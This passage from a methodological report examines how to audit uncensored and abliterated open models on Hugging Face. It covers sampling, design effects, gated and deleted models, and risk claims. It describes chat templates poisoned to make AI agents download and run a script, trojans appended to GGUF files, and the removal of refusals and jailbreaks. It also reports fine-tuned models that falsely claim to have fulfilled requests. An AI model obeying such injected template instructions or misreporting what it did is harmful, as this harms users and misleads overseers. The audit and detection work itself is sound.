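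Compliance also varies within a subject. On labour exploitation, the models never helped to exploit migrants but gave guidance on monitoring workers 84% of the time. Some people would consider workplace monitoring legitimate, so some of the compliance the test records reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful. Sokhansanj's 50 requests raise the same problem. At least 14 relate to Chinese regulations, and these include requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty as well as for instructions for hacking a government database.

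Sending the parent the same requests doesn't remove this problem, because a parent that already complies can't get much worse. Mistral Nemo, one of the five models, gave surveillance designs every time but helped with trafficking in only 26.7% of its answers. A derivative that refused nothing would show no increase over Mistral Nemo on surveillance and a 73-point increase on trafficking. An auditor could publish almost any figure between those two by changing the mix of requests.

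The auditor should therefore report the results for each subject separately. If she also needs one overall figure, she should set each subject's weight before testing and publish the weights with the result.

Gemma 3 27B was the judge in this study and also one of the five models tested, so it graded its own answers. Llama 3.3 70B regraded 140 answers from the other four models and agreed with Gemma on compliance 94.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. Llama was the worst judge in Sokhansanj's study. Different instructions and scoring scales may explain part of the improvement, but this study compared Llama with another language model instead of a human reader, and two models can make the same mistakes.

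### Testing one model in place of its relatives

An auditor could test far fewer models if she could predict a model's result from those of its relatives. Horwitz and colleagues tried this for scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They used a connected group of 17,500 models around Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had a known score. They predicted a model's score by averaging the scores of the nearest models in the family graph, measuring distance by the number of links.

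| Method | Average error in points | Correlation with the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every model | 8.5 | none |
| Nearest model | 3.2 | 0.86 |
| Average of the five nearest | 3.1 | 0.89 |

A single relative was nearly as informative as five. Results were similar for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where the error fell from 7.5 points to 2.7.

Refusals are probably harder to predict this way. Knowledge and general ability build up over a long training run and tend to survive small changes, but someone can remove most refusals in a single step. An abliterated model may have a safe parent and 20 safe siblings, so the average of its neighbours' scores would be wrong for the very model the auditor is looking for. The 300 scored models may also be better known than the rest of the group.

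Predictions are still useful if the auditor also tests a random sample of models to correct them. Suppose she predicts compliance rates for 1,000 models and the average prediction is 30%. She then tests 50 of them at random and finds that their true rates average 6 points above the predictions. Her corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 36%. Its precision depends on how much the prediction errors vary, rather than how much the true rates vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points for the errors and 25 points for the true rates, the standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the same 50 tests without predictions. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

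The similarity of relatives also has a cost. When a sample contains several near-identical models, it holds less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of models in each group and ρ is the correlation between the results of two models from the same group. If ρ is 0, relatives are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1, they always give the same result.

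Suppose an auditor tests 20 uncensored models and four compressed copies of each, for a total of 100 repositories, and ρ is 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, so the 100 repositories count as 100/4.6, or about 22 independent ones. She would have learned nearly as much from 20 tests, using one model from each group of five.

Ignoring the design effect makes the results look too certain. If 30 of the 100 repositories comply with most requests, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 21% to 39%. The design effect multiplies the standard error by √4.6, which widens the interval to about 11% to 49%. If 300 repositories in such groups all pass, they count as about 65 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.6% instead of 1% for the share of harmful models.

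Separate fine-tunes of one base model will have a much lower ρ than compressed copies. At ρ = 0.1, the same 100 repositories would count as 71. The auditor can estimate ρ by testing every model in a few groups before deciding how many to test in the rest. If the groups differ in size and she wants to estimate the share of repositories, she should weight each tested model by the number of repositories in its group.

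Repeated requests also form groups. Bugaud reports that intervals that accounted for the repeats were about 1.4 times as wide as those that treated every answer as independent. The design effect was therefore about 2, so the 300 answers on each subject carried about as much information as 150 independent ones.

### Testing image models

Image models need a different test, because the harm is in the picture and often depends on whom it shows. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined how much Hugging Face and Civitai, another model hub, are used to share models that make deepfakes. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Hugging Face that also ran some of the models. The audit was about sexual images of real people made without their consent, and it had three parts.

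The first part covered Spaces, which are demonstrations that let people use a model in their browser. The researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks. For Spaces that produce images or video, a language model read the source code to check whether they screened requests or results. Only 3% screened results, and none screened requests.

Missing filters would matter little if the underlying models refused such requests themselves, so the researchers tested the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest for image editing. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single instruction to make the person topless. Seven of the top nine models complied.

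Seven of the nine models complied, which shows that popular models can do so without any special effort. The proportion can't be applied to image models in general, because the nine came from the top of a ranking. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the share that comply would run from 40% to 97%. Each model received only one request, so the two that didn't comply might have done so with different wording. The researchers also didn't compare the models with their parent models, so the test doesn't show whether someone removed safeguards or the original developers never added any.

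In the third part, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded users' requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Over a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. The researchers checked some of the classifications by hand but reported no error rate.

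Audits of language models usually lack this kind of evidence. Bugaud's results show that an overall compliance rate depends on the mix of requests, and a record of real requests provides a mix the auditor didn't invent. However, to protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that could identify users, so they can't tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each version would count separately. The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content, but repeated attempts could have pushed the figure up.

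A follow-up paper, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), replaces the manual test with an automatic one. The method checks both whether the result is sexual and whether its face still matches the face in the original picture, because an explicit picture of an invented person isn't abuse of a real one. The cut-off for a match is arbitrary. The method misses sexual images of celebrities made without an original picture, and standard nudity detectors miss degrading pictures in which the person remains dressed.

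Automatic testing is feasible for most of these Spaces. Of the 55 most popular ones for image editing, 83% use Gradio, a toolkit that also lets programs send requests. Bouchaud and Faddoul ran their system in August 2026 and found several Spaces that could undress people, but they don't report error rates or how many Spaces they tested. Their results show that the approach works, but not how common such Spaces are.

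### Scanning every file

When a question doesn't require running a model, an auditor can check the whole hub instead of a sample. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious code and hidden instructions in GGUF files, and found them in five repositories.

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table that lists where each block of weights is stored. Programs that load the model read only those blocks and ignore anything after the last one. An attacker can therefore add a whole program to the end of the file without affecting the model. An account called Mir2k added remote-control software for Windows to two uncensored models this way. The hidden program does nothing by itself. On 26 November the attacker rewrote the models' chat templates so that every answer would begin with a command for the user to run, which would extract and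 start the program.

According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the other three repositories contained no such program. Their templates targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the templates added a false instruction to download and run a script.

A scanner can look for both tricks without downloading the weights. The template is near the start of the file, and the table shows where the last block of weights ends, so a file longer than the table implies has had something added. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hub had 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, which would take about eight months to download at one gigabit per second.

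These models were five of 226,310, so a random sample of 300 GGUF repositories would have had about a 0.7% chance of including any of them. A complete scan has no sampling error, but it can only find the kinds of attack that its author thought of. Düzgün describes four places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden, and real attackers had used two of them. The scan found five repositories, but others may hide code in ways that nobody has looked for.

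The five repositories had 2,428 downloads between them. The title of Düzgün's article refers to the downloads as victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that fewer people may have been affected. Downloading an infected file does no damage unless a person or an agent runs the command.

A file scan can't replace the tests described above, because the header doesn't show whether a model will refuse a request, but the two methods can support each other. At least four of the five malicious repositories had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, so an auditor who collects such models should run them on an isolated machine, without network access or permission to execute commands. Before testing, she can also extract every derivative's chat template and compare it with the parent's to find any added instructions that could affect the compliance rate.

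## Gated, renamed, deleted and offline models

An auditor who draws a random sample from a complete list of repositories will still be unable to test some of the models. Some will be gated, and others will have disappeared since she made the list. The list also leaves out models that people keep only on their own computers. Her options for dealing with a missing model depend on how much she still knows about it. She can usually see a gated model's name, declared parent and download count, but she has nothing to look up for a fine-tune kept on someone's laptop.

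### Models behind a gate

Anyone can see a gated repository's page, but only users with permission can download its files. Approval is automatic by default, and users get access as soon as they agree to share their contact information, according to Hugging Face. The owner can instead choose manual approval and decide on each request. Hugging Face's documentation includes an example warning to applicants that this may take two or three days.

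The owner of a gated model can refuse access on the hub, but the weights may still be available elsewhere. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had obtained the model through Meta's website but couldn't get access on Hugging Face. According to the reply, Meta's employees make these decisions and Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene.

A program can check in advance whether the hub marks a repository's gate as "auto" or "manual", but a reply in *How to programmatically determine if a given model requires an API token* warns that the value may be empty unless the program requests it explicitly. An auditor who takes an empty value to mean "not gated" will overestimate how many models she can download.

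Gated models receive a small share of downloads. In the head sample of 2,875 popular models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models that only require users to accept conditions had 2.4% of downloads in 2025, and those that also require users to provide information had another 1.2%. The paper describes gating as increasing, but the first group's share fell from 3.3% in 2024.

If an audit misses 3.6% of downloads and finds that 30% of the rest go to harmful models, their true share of all downloads is between 28.9% and 32.5%. That range is narrow, but the 3.6% covers every kind of model, including image classifiers. The missing share could be much higher in a single family of language models, especially one like Llama, whose official versions are gated.

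A missing parent also limits an audit more than a missing derivative does. Without the parent, the auditor can still measure how often each derivative complies with harmful requests, but she can't tell how much of that compliance was already present in the parent.

Whoever uploads a derivative controls access to its repository, so a derivative of a gated model can be ungated. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that third parties who host a model don't necessarily require the login that the original host does. An auditor can therefore often test a gated model's derivatives, and may also find an ungated copy of the parent. Anyone with access to the original can confirm that the copy is genuine by comparing file hashes.

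Some uncensored models are gated as well. Stokel-Walker describes an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Users must accept conditions to access the abliterated version's files, and its uploader, Audnai, claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Leaving out gated models like this one makes the hub look safer than it is, while leaving out gated official releases makes it look more harmful.

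The best way to handle gated models is to request access to every one in the sample at the start and report how many owners agreed, refused or never answered. Replacing a refused model with the next one on the list hides the problem, because the sample reaches its planned size but represents only models whose owners gave the auditor access.

Hugging Face can also disable a repository. It disabled the five in which Düzgün found malicious code or hidden instructions, though Faisal reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama. An auditor who had drawn one of the five but not yet downloaded it could not have tested it. Leaving out such models makes the hub look safer than it was. An auditor can limit these losses by downloading the whole sample as soon as she has drawn it.

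### Models under another name

When an owner renames a repository, the hub redirects the old address to the new one, according to a reply in the forum thread *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*. Old lists of models therefore keep working, but an auditor who combines lists from different months may count the same repository twice under different names. She can avoid this by following every address to its current location before removing duplicates.

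Renaming causes more trouble in the metadata, where a derivative may still list its parent under the old name. A person who clicks the link will reach the right page, but a program that compares names as plain text will treat the old and new names as two different parents and split the family between them.

Repositories can change accounts as well as names. On Hugging Face, owners can move a repository between their own account and an organisation in which they have the necessary rights, but not directly to another user (*Repository Settings*). If someone who makes uncensored models moves half of them to an organisation, a count by account will record two producers instead of one.

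A re-upload is a separate repository, so no redirect connects it to the original. Its uploader can choose any name and leave the parent field empty. If the files are unchanged, their hashes will still match those of the original.

A keyword search can easily miss an uncensored model, whether or not the uploader meant to hide it. Audnai offers a version of Kimi K3.1 with "unrestricted" in its name, which a search of repository names for "uncensored" and "abliterated" would miss. The longer list of terms in Sokhansanj's study would catch it, but an uploader who worries about removal could choose a name that no list contains. Keyword counts of uncensored models are therefore likely to be too low, and the undercount could grow if Hugging Face removes more models because of their labels.

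Custom names also make it harder to trace a model to its base. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* could not identify the base model for 777 of its 12,360 entries (6.3%). Most of these were repackaged copies of models with invented names and no parent in the metadata. For example, one uploader might call an altered Llama model "Nightfall-8B" and another might convert it to GGUF, without either page mentioning Llama.

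There are too few unresolved entries to change the overall result much. 10a Labs attributes 38% of the models to Chinese base models. If every unresolved entry also had a Chinese base model, the figure would be about 44%. The effect on a single family could be larger, because the unresolved entries may be concentrated in it. Weight fingerprints can recover many of the missing links to base models, since they work on GGUF files and don't depend on names.

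### Deleted models and survivor bias

After 10a Labs collected its survey data, the Triangle104 account disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, including 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the owner or Hugging Face removed them.

The same survey run a few months later would have found 7,228 compressed copies instead of 8,164, and 2.1 copies for each original instead of 2.4. The company argues that removing an account has little effect on what people can obtain, because copies survive elsewhere. That is plausible, since several accounts often convert the same model, but the company didn't count how many of the 936 lost copies had an equivalent under another account. An auditor with a saved list could count them by searching for other conversions of each original.

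Survivor bias arises when an auditor tests the models that remain and draws conclusions about all the models ever released. Suppose users upload 1,000 models in January, of which 200 are harmful. By December, half of the harmful models and a tenth of the others are no longer available. The hub then has 820 models, of which 100, or 12%, are harmful. That figure is correct for the models available in December, but it is well below the 20% of uploaded models that were harmful.

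Deletions can also bias the estimated success rate upward. If ten people try to remove a model's refusals and five fail, four of those five may delete their failed attempts. An auditor would then find five successes among six models and conclude that the technique works 83% of the time, when it works half the time.

Missing models can also distort growth rates. The 10a Labs survey dates each repository by when it was published, but it includes only those still online when the data were collected, and older models had more time to disappear. If 2% of original uncensored models disappeared every month, about 26% of those published between January 2024 and October 2025 would have been gone by early March 2026, but only 4% of those published later. The survey's monthly rates of 89 and 338 would then imply true rates of about 120 and 353, and production would have grown about threefold after Heretic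 came into wide use, instead of nearly fourfold. The 2% is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured how quickly these models disappear.

Hugging Face's own removals are hard to predict. Stokel-Walker reports that the company took down a GLM-5.3 derivative in early October 2026 that Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". The hub's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for any of these. Other models by Audnai stayed up, as did another uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". The company didn't answer when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

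If the hub tends to remove the most openly harmful models, an audit of the remaining models will understate how harmful the released models were. It may also miss models that people still use, because removing a repository doesn't delete the copies users have already downloaded.

Auditors can reduce survivor bias by taking dated snapshots of the hub. The simplest snapshot records every repository's name, version, tags, declared parent and download count. It lets auditors identify models that later disappear, but not test them. A fuller snapshot includes the weights. At about 15 GB each, 200 seven-billion-parameter models take up 3 TB, which fits on one hard drive, so saving the weights of a random sample is practical even though saving the whole hub isn't.

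With two snapshots, an auditor can estimate how quickly models disappear and whether harmful ones disappear faster. For example, she might save and test 400 models and find that 100 are harmful. If 30 of the harmful models and 30 of the others are gone six months later, the loss rates are 30% and 10%. An auditor who tested only the 340 remaining models would find that 21% are harmful, compared with 25% of the original sample.

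A model whose page is missing may become available again. According to Hugging Face, when an owner makes a repository private, it disappears from other users' search results and its address returns "404 - Repo not found". The owner can make it public again at any time. An auditor should therefore check more than once and record the model as unavailable instead of deleted.

For older models, an auditor could use the weekly download history in *Economies of Open Intelligence* as a partial snapshot and check which of the models in it are still online. The history leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, but obscure uploads may well disappear most often.

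Deletions also make it harder to compare a derivative with its parent. Nearly 5% of the source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified were no longer on the hub. If only a compressed copy of the parent survives, the auditor can compress the derivative in the same way before comparing them. If she leaves the derivative uncompressed, she might mistake an effect of compression for an effect of fine-tuning.

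### Private models and other registries

Some altered models never appear on a hub. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes Abliteration AI, a company that says it removed refusals from GLM-5.3 itself. The company sells access to the model on its own servers and doesn't offer the weights for download, so a search of Hugging Face can't find it.

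Other commercial models are easier to trace. Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, commissioned one called Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face, so an auditor can test the weights without using Venice's service. If a model is available only as a service, the auditor has to rely on its answers alone.

Private individuals can also make altered models cheaply and use them for fraud without uploading them. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, describe language models fine-tuned to imitate one person's emails. The training takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200. In an earlier experiment that they review, models trained on 75 emails produced messages that human judges rated as genuine more than half the time, even though the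 judges had been told to be suspicious. Iofinova and colleagues ran a similar-sized model on a laptop, and it took about 20 seconds to write a 200-word email.

It isn't clear which way leaving out private models biases an audit. People with harmful purposes have a reason to keep their models private, but so do companies that fine-tune models on confidential documents. An auditor can't correct for private models by assuming they resemble public ones. She could survey people who fine-tune models and ask how many they publish, though those with something to hide are unlikely to answer.

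Ollama is probably the most important omission for uncensored language models. Users can download a model from its registry with a single command, and Hugging Face's counters don't record those downloads. 10a Labs found that 43% of the 1,643 GitHub applications it surveyed mention Ollama in their README files, compared with 14% that mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A mention doesn't show how many people use an application, and the survey covered only public code. Still, the figures suggest that developers often obtain these models in ways that Hugging Face's download counts miss.

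Even the application survey has gaps. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some results for Chinese and Japanese terms, so the survey probably undercounts applications in these languages. It also found 110 applications that mention Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model through a chatbot without visiting a model hub.

There is much less evidence about the other registries. Sokhansanj describes Civitai, ModelScope and GitHub as far less widely used than Hugging Face for distributing language models, but gives no download figures for them. ModelScope is a Chinese hub, and according to Sokhansanj, the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined Civitai, but studied image models. The 10a Labs survey covers neither ModelScope nor Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site. Over a third of the uncensored models on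 Hugging Face are built on Chinese base models, so an audit that ignores Chinese sites could miss many derivatives of those base models.

Sokhansanj also argues that there is no evidence of different patterns on other registries, but this doesn't show that the patterns are the same. The application survey suggests that they differ, since Dolphin models were far more common in it than huihui-ai's much-copied ones. An auditor who weights results by Hugging Face downloads alone could give the wrong models the most weight.

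Commercial services that host many models were a smaller gap, at least in 2025. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter on 3 October of that year. But these services create a problem for weighting models by downloads, even when the model is on the hub, because a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers while the hub counts a single download.

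### Who can see the downloads

A model's download count can be missing even when the model is available. Sokhansanj reports that Hugging Face hid or didn't track downloads for some of the uncensored repositories in the study. An auditor can test such a model but can't use downloads to decide how much weight to give the result.

One hidden download count can greatly change the download share of harmful models. Suppose the visible counts total 1,000,000 downloads, 300,000 of them for harmful models, and one more harmful model has no visible count. If it had 10,000 downloads, the download share would rise from 30.0% to 30.7%, but if it had 500,000, the share would be 53.3%. The number of likes, which the hub also publishes, may indicate which case is more plausible. The model share doesn't depend on download counts, so the auditor can include the model there without guessing its downloads.

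Hugging Face's internal logs, which Nvidia may soon own, would resolve some of this uncertainty. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026). He promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware, but he didn't mention download records or researchers' access to data.

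Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hasn't gone through. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) tracks the company's promises, including one that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. None takes effect until the sale is complete.

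For now, auditors have the same access as before. According to Techzine, the purchase would let Nvidia see directly who deploys which models. Outside auditors lack this information, and Nvidia could expand or reduce what it shares with them. Saving the public counts regularly is an easy precaution against losing access to them.

### How far the missing models could change the result

In the earlier example of 1,000 fine-tunes, the true share could be anywhere between 24% and 44% because 200 were missing from the list. The same worst-case calculation works for downloads. If c is the share of downloads that go to models the auditor can test, and r is the share of those downloads that go to harmful models, then the true share of all downloads that go to harmful models is between cr and cr + (1 − c). With c = 80% and r = 30%, the range is again 24% to 44%.

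If r is an estimate with a 95% interval from 25% to 35%, the range widens to between 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% and 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 = 48%.

These limits are often too wide to be useful on their own, but the auditor can also work out what would have to be true of the missing models for her conclusion to be wrong. For the true share to reach 40%, harmful models would have to account for (0.40 − 0.24)/0.20 = 80% of the missing downloads. That is hard to believe if most of the missing models are official releases behind a gate, but quite possible if the hub removed them for helping with cyberattacks.

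She can narrow the range by recovering some of the missing models. Suppose that, of the missing 20% of downloads, 5 points belong to gated models whose owners let her in and another 5 to deleted models with surviving copies. The remaining 10 points are out of reach. She finds that 10% of the gated models' downloads and 60% of the deleted models' downloads went to harmful ones. The new limits are

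lowest = 24 + 0.5 + 3 = 27.5%

highest = 27.5 + 10 = 37.5%.

The range is now half as wide. The deleted models contributed six times as much to the total as the gated ones, so assuming all missing models were alike would have been a mistake.

The calculation requires the auditor to know what share of downloads is missing. She can usually work out that share for gated models, because the hub shows their download counts, and for deleted models if she saved the counts before they were deleted. She has no total for other registries. If their combined downloads equalled Hugging Face's, the tested models would account for 40% of all downloads instead of 80%, and the limits would be 12% and 72%. Until someone measures those downloads, she can calculate limits only for the public repositories on Hugging Face on a stated date.

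## From audit results to claims about ecosystem risk

Suppose an auditor finds that derivatives comply with 80% of harmful requests and their parents with 20%. It is tempting to conclude that the open-model ecosystem has become more dangerous, but that conclusion needs five premises besides the test result:

1. The sampling frame covers the models that people can get.
2. The tested models represent the frame.
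3. Downloads track use.
4. Compliance gives useful help to someone who would do harm.
5. That person couldn't have got the same help elsewhere.

Calling an ecosystem "more dangerous" also requires a point of comparison. An audit on a single date compares derivatives with their parents but doesn't measure change from one year to the next. To measure that change, the auditor would have to repeat the audit with the same requests, grading rule and sampling method.

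*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post by the AI security company Alice, describes how the company altered six models to remove their refusals and sent each one 110 dangerous prompts. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of them. Alice compared each model with its own original, so this is good evidence that the technique works. Orr also writes that altered models have had millions of downloads and that any teenager can immediately get detailed instructions for serious crimes. The evidence isn't enough to establish this wider risk, because Alice made the six models itself instead of drawing them from a hub, the download counts don't show how many people were involved, and a compliance rate doesn't show whether the instructions would work.

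### Coverage and representativeness

Searches of Hugging Face have found thousands of uncensored models, but no search covers every registry, private copy and unlabelled model. An auditor can limit her claim to the repositories she could list, but the claim then won't cover the whole ecosystem. If she publishes worst-case bounds instead, the range may be too wide to be useful.

Random sampling is the best reason to think that the tested models represent the list. Lin and colleagues drew some of their models at random, but the models behind Sokhansanj's 80% compliance rate were not a random sample. Some useful claims don't need a random sample. For example, if an auditor tests the 20 most-downloaded derivatives of a base model, her results describe those 20 directly.

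### Downloads as a proxy for use

*Economies of Open Intelligence* calls downloads by far the most reliable measure of adoption, once repeat downloads and rarely used models are filtered out. *The ATOM Report* supports this, finding that downloads correlate strongly with all other available usage data.

Downloads and use agree better on broad trends than on individual developers. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads and those of the next eight major developers had 71.2 million combined, so Qwen had 68% of the nine developers' total. OpenRouter's data measures use by how much text models process. Chinese developers had 72.7% of open-model use there in January, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi alone had 58.3%, leaving at most 14.4% for Qwen. The OpenRouter figures cover only each month's ten most-used models, so they undercount developers with many small ones, but the gap is still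 very large. *The ATOM Report* also tracks only about 1,500 mainstream models, so the correlation may not hold for obscure derivatives.

The main objection to using downloads is that the number of users per download varies. One person may download a model many times, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Even the daily records that Hugging Face provides to publishers don't remove repeat downloads.

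These problems distort the result only if they affect uncensored models more or less than others. Let d be the share of downloads that go to uncensored models, and let k be their number of users per download relative to other models. Their share of users is then

kd/(kd + 1 − d).

If d is 2%, the share of users is 2% when k is 1, 5.8% when k is 3 and 0.7% when k is one third. Nobody seems to have measured k, and likes are not much help in estimating it. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and downloads, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both.

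### Servers, applications and documented misuse

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for deployed models directly in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanning the internet daily for a year for Ollama servers whose owners had left them open to anyone. They found 152,137 addresses and recorded which models each server had installed. The most common model, smollm2:135m, made up 8% of all recorded entries and is about a fiftieth the size of a typical seven-billion-parameter model. The top ten models made up 34% of entries, and none has a name that suggests it is uncensored. The remaining entries were spread over some 26,000 other names.

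SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a similar survey with the internet-scanning company Censys, found standard "uncensored" instructions on at least 201 of 175,108 servers, or about 0.1%. This is a lower bound because the researchers could see only some of the instructions, and it isn't a count of uncensored models, which don't need such instructions.

Both surveys are better evidence of deployment than download counts, but they cover only servers exposed to the internet. A person who runs an uncensored model on a laptop, as Ollama's default settings allow, would not appear in either. An installed model may also go unused.

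Applications are one step closer to use than models on the hub. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* surveys GitHub projects and reports that new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before Heretic greatly increased the supply of uncensored models, so demand for applications evidently doesn't just follow the number of models on the hub. Popularity also depends on how it is measured. Huihui-ai's models power only 7% of the applications, but those applications have about 37% of the stars.

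Documented misuse is the most direct evidence of harm, but it is hard to connect to derivatives. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the total doesn't separate uncensored models from ordinary chatbots, which people have also used to plan violence. It also doesn't show whether the attacks would have happened without AI.

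Public evidence about the misuse of uncensored models is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research an attack. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. These cases show that some people with harmful aims seek out such models, but not how many people do or how much the models help them. The small number of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a model running on someone's own computer leaves few traces for investigators.

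### Compliance as a proxy for help

A model can answer a harmful request and still be useless to the person who asked. To measure this safely, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then used eight existing methods to get round the refusals. The models answered, but their accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

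*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that one kind of further training produced models that claimed to have fulfilled requests whether or not they could. Abliterated models generally stayed closer to the original model. A judge that grades only willingness would give both kinds the highest score.

An increase in compliance can be much larger than the increase in useful help. Suppose a derivative complies with 80% of requests and 30% of those answers are useful, while its parent complies with 20% and 60% of its answers are useful. The derivative then gives useful help on 24% of requests and the parent on 12%, so useful help has doubled while compliance has quadrupled.

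*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested five Claude models on biology questions and found that the more capable models lost less of their usefulness when jailbroken, although some loss persisted on tasks that require a lot of reasoning. These were closed models with their weights intact, and the questions were harmless. The result suggests that auditors shouldn't assume an uncensored version of a capable model is incompetent, but they still have to test each one.

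Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how useful models' answers were, as well as how often the models complied. In July 2026 it published the results of almost 2,500 prompts sent to 27 models, including two abliterated open-weight models. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. Around a third of the answers gave a potential attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

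The models refused fully in 57% of answers. If all the usable help came from the other 43%, nearly a quarter of those answers were of no real use. But the published figures for the two abliterated models are compliance rates, so they don't measure how much of their output was useful.

If each of the 27 models received the same number of prompts, the other 25 gave something other than a full refusal about 39% of the time. The two abliterated models therefore complied at least twice as often, but this compares them with a mixture of other models instead of their own parents. Two models are also far too few to estimate a rate for abliterated models in general.

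In 15% of answers, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. A test that searches for refusal phrases, like the one Lin and colleagues used, would probably count many of these answers as refusals.

The organisation describes its results as a conservative floor because it asked only single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. Persistent users would probably get more help, but refusal rates for the other 125 kinds of misuse could be higher or lower. Even among the weapons the test covered, refusal rates ranged from around 80% for one kind to about a third for others.

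### What was available anyway

If a model only reproduces what people can already get easily, it adds very little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging open-weight releases by the risk they add, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave particular weight to added harm because it could not meaningfully intervene after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, so the release added little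 on this test.

A comparison with existing models can miss a gradual increase, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each add 3% to what a malicious user can do, each looks minor, but together they add 34%.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told NPR that AI is an information tool similar to a search engine. On this view, an uncensored model mostly makes public information easier to find. The safeguards on ordinary models are also often easy to get past, which further weakens the case against uncensored ones. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

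*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) is good evidence that language models add something to what novices can do in biology with a search engine. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards, so the study gives little reason to think that removing refusals would have added much more.

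However, the participants were study volunteers who, unlike someone planning a crime, had no reason to hide what they were doing. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, points out that a company running a closed model can screen requests and close accounts. Nobody can do either for a model on a private computer, and the user can keep the model indefinitely. Privacy could therefore be valuable to someone planning a crime even if an ordinary chatbot would have given the same answer.

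An uncensored model may also encourage its user, which a list of search results doesn't do. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worries about an isolated person whose only companion is a chatbot that enthusiastically endorses a plan for violence. Uncensored models could plausibly add risk through both privacy and encouragement, but compliance rates don't measure either.

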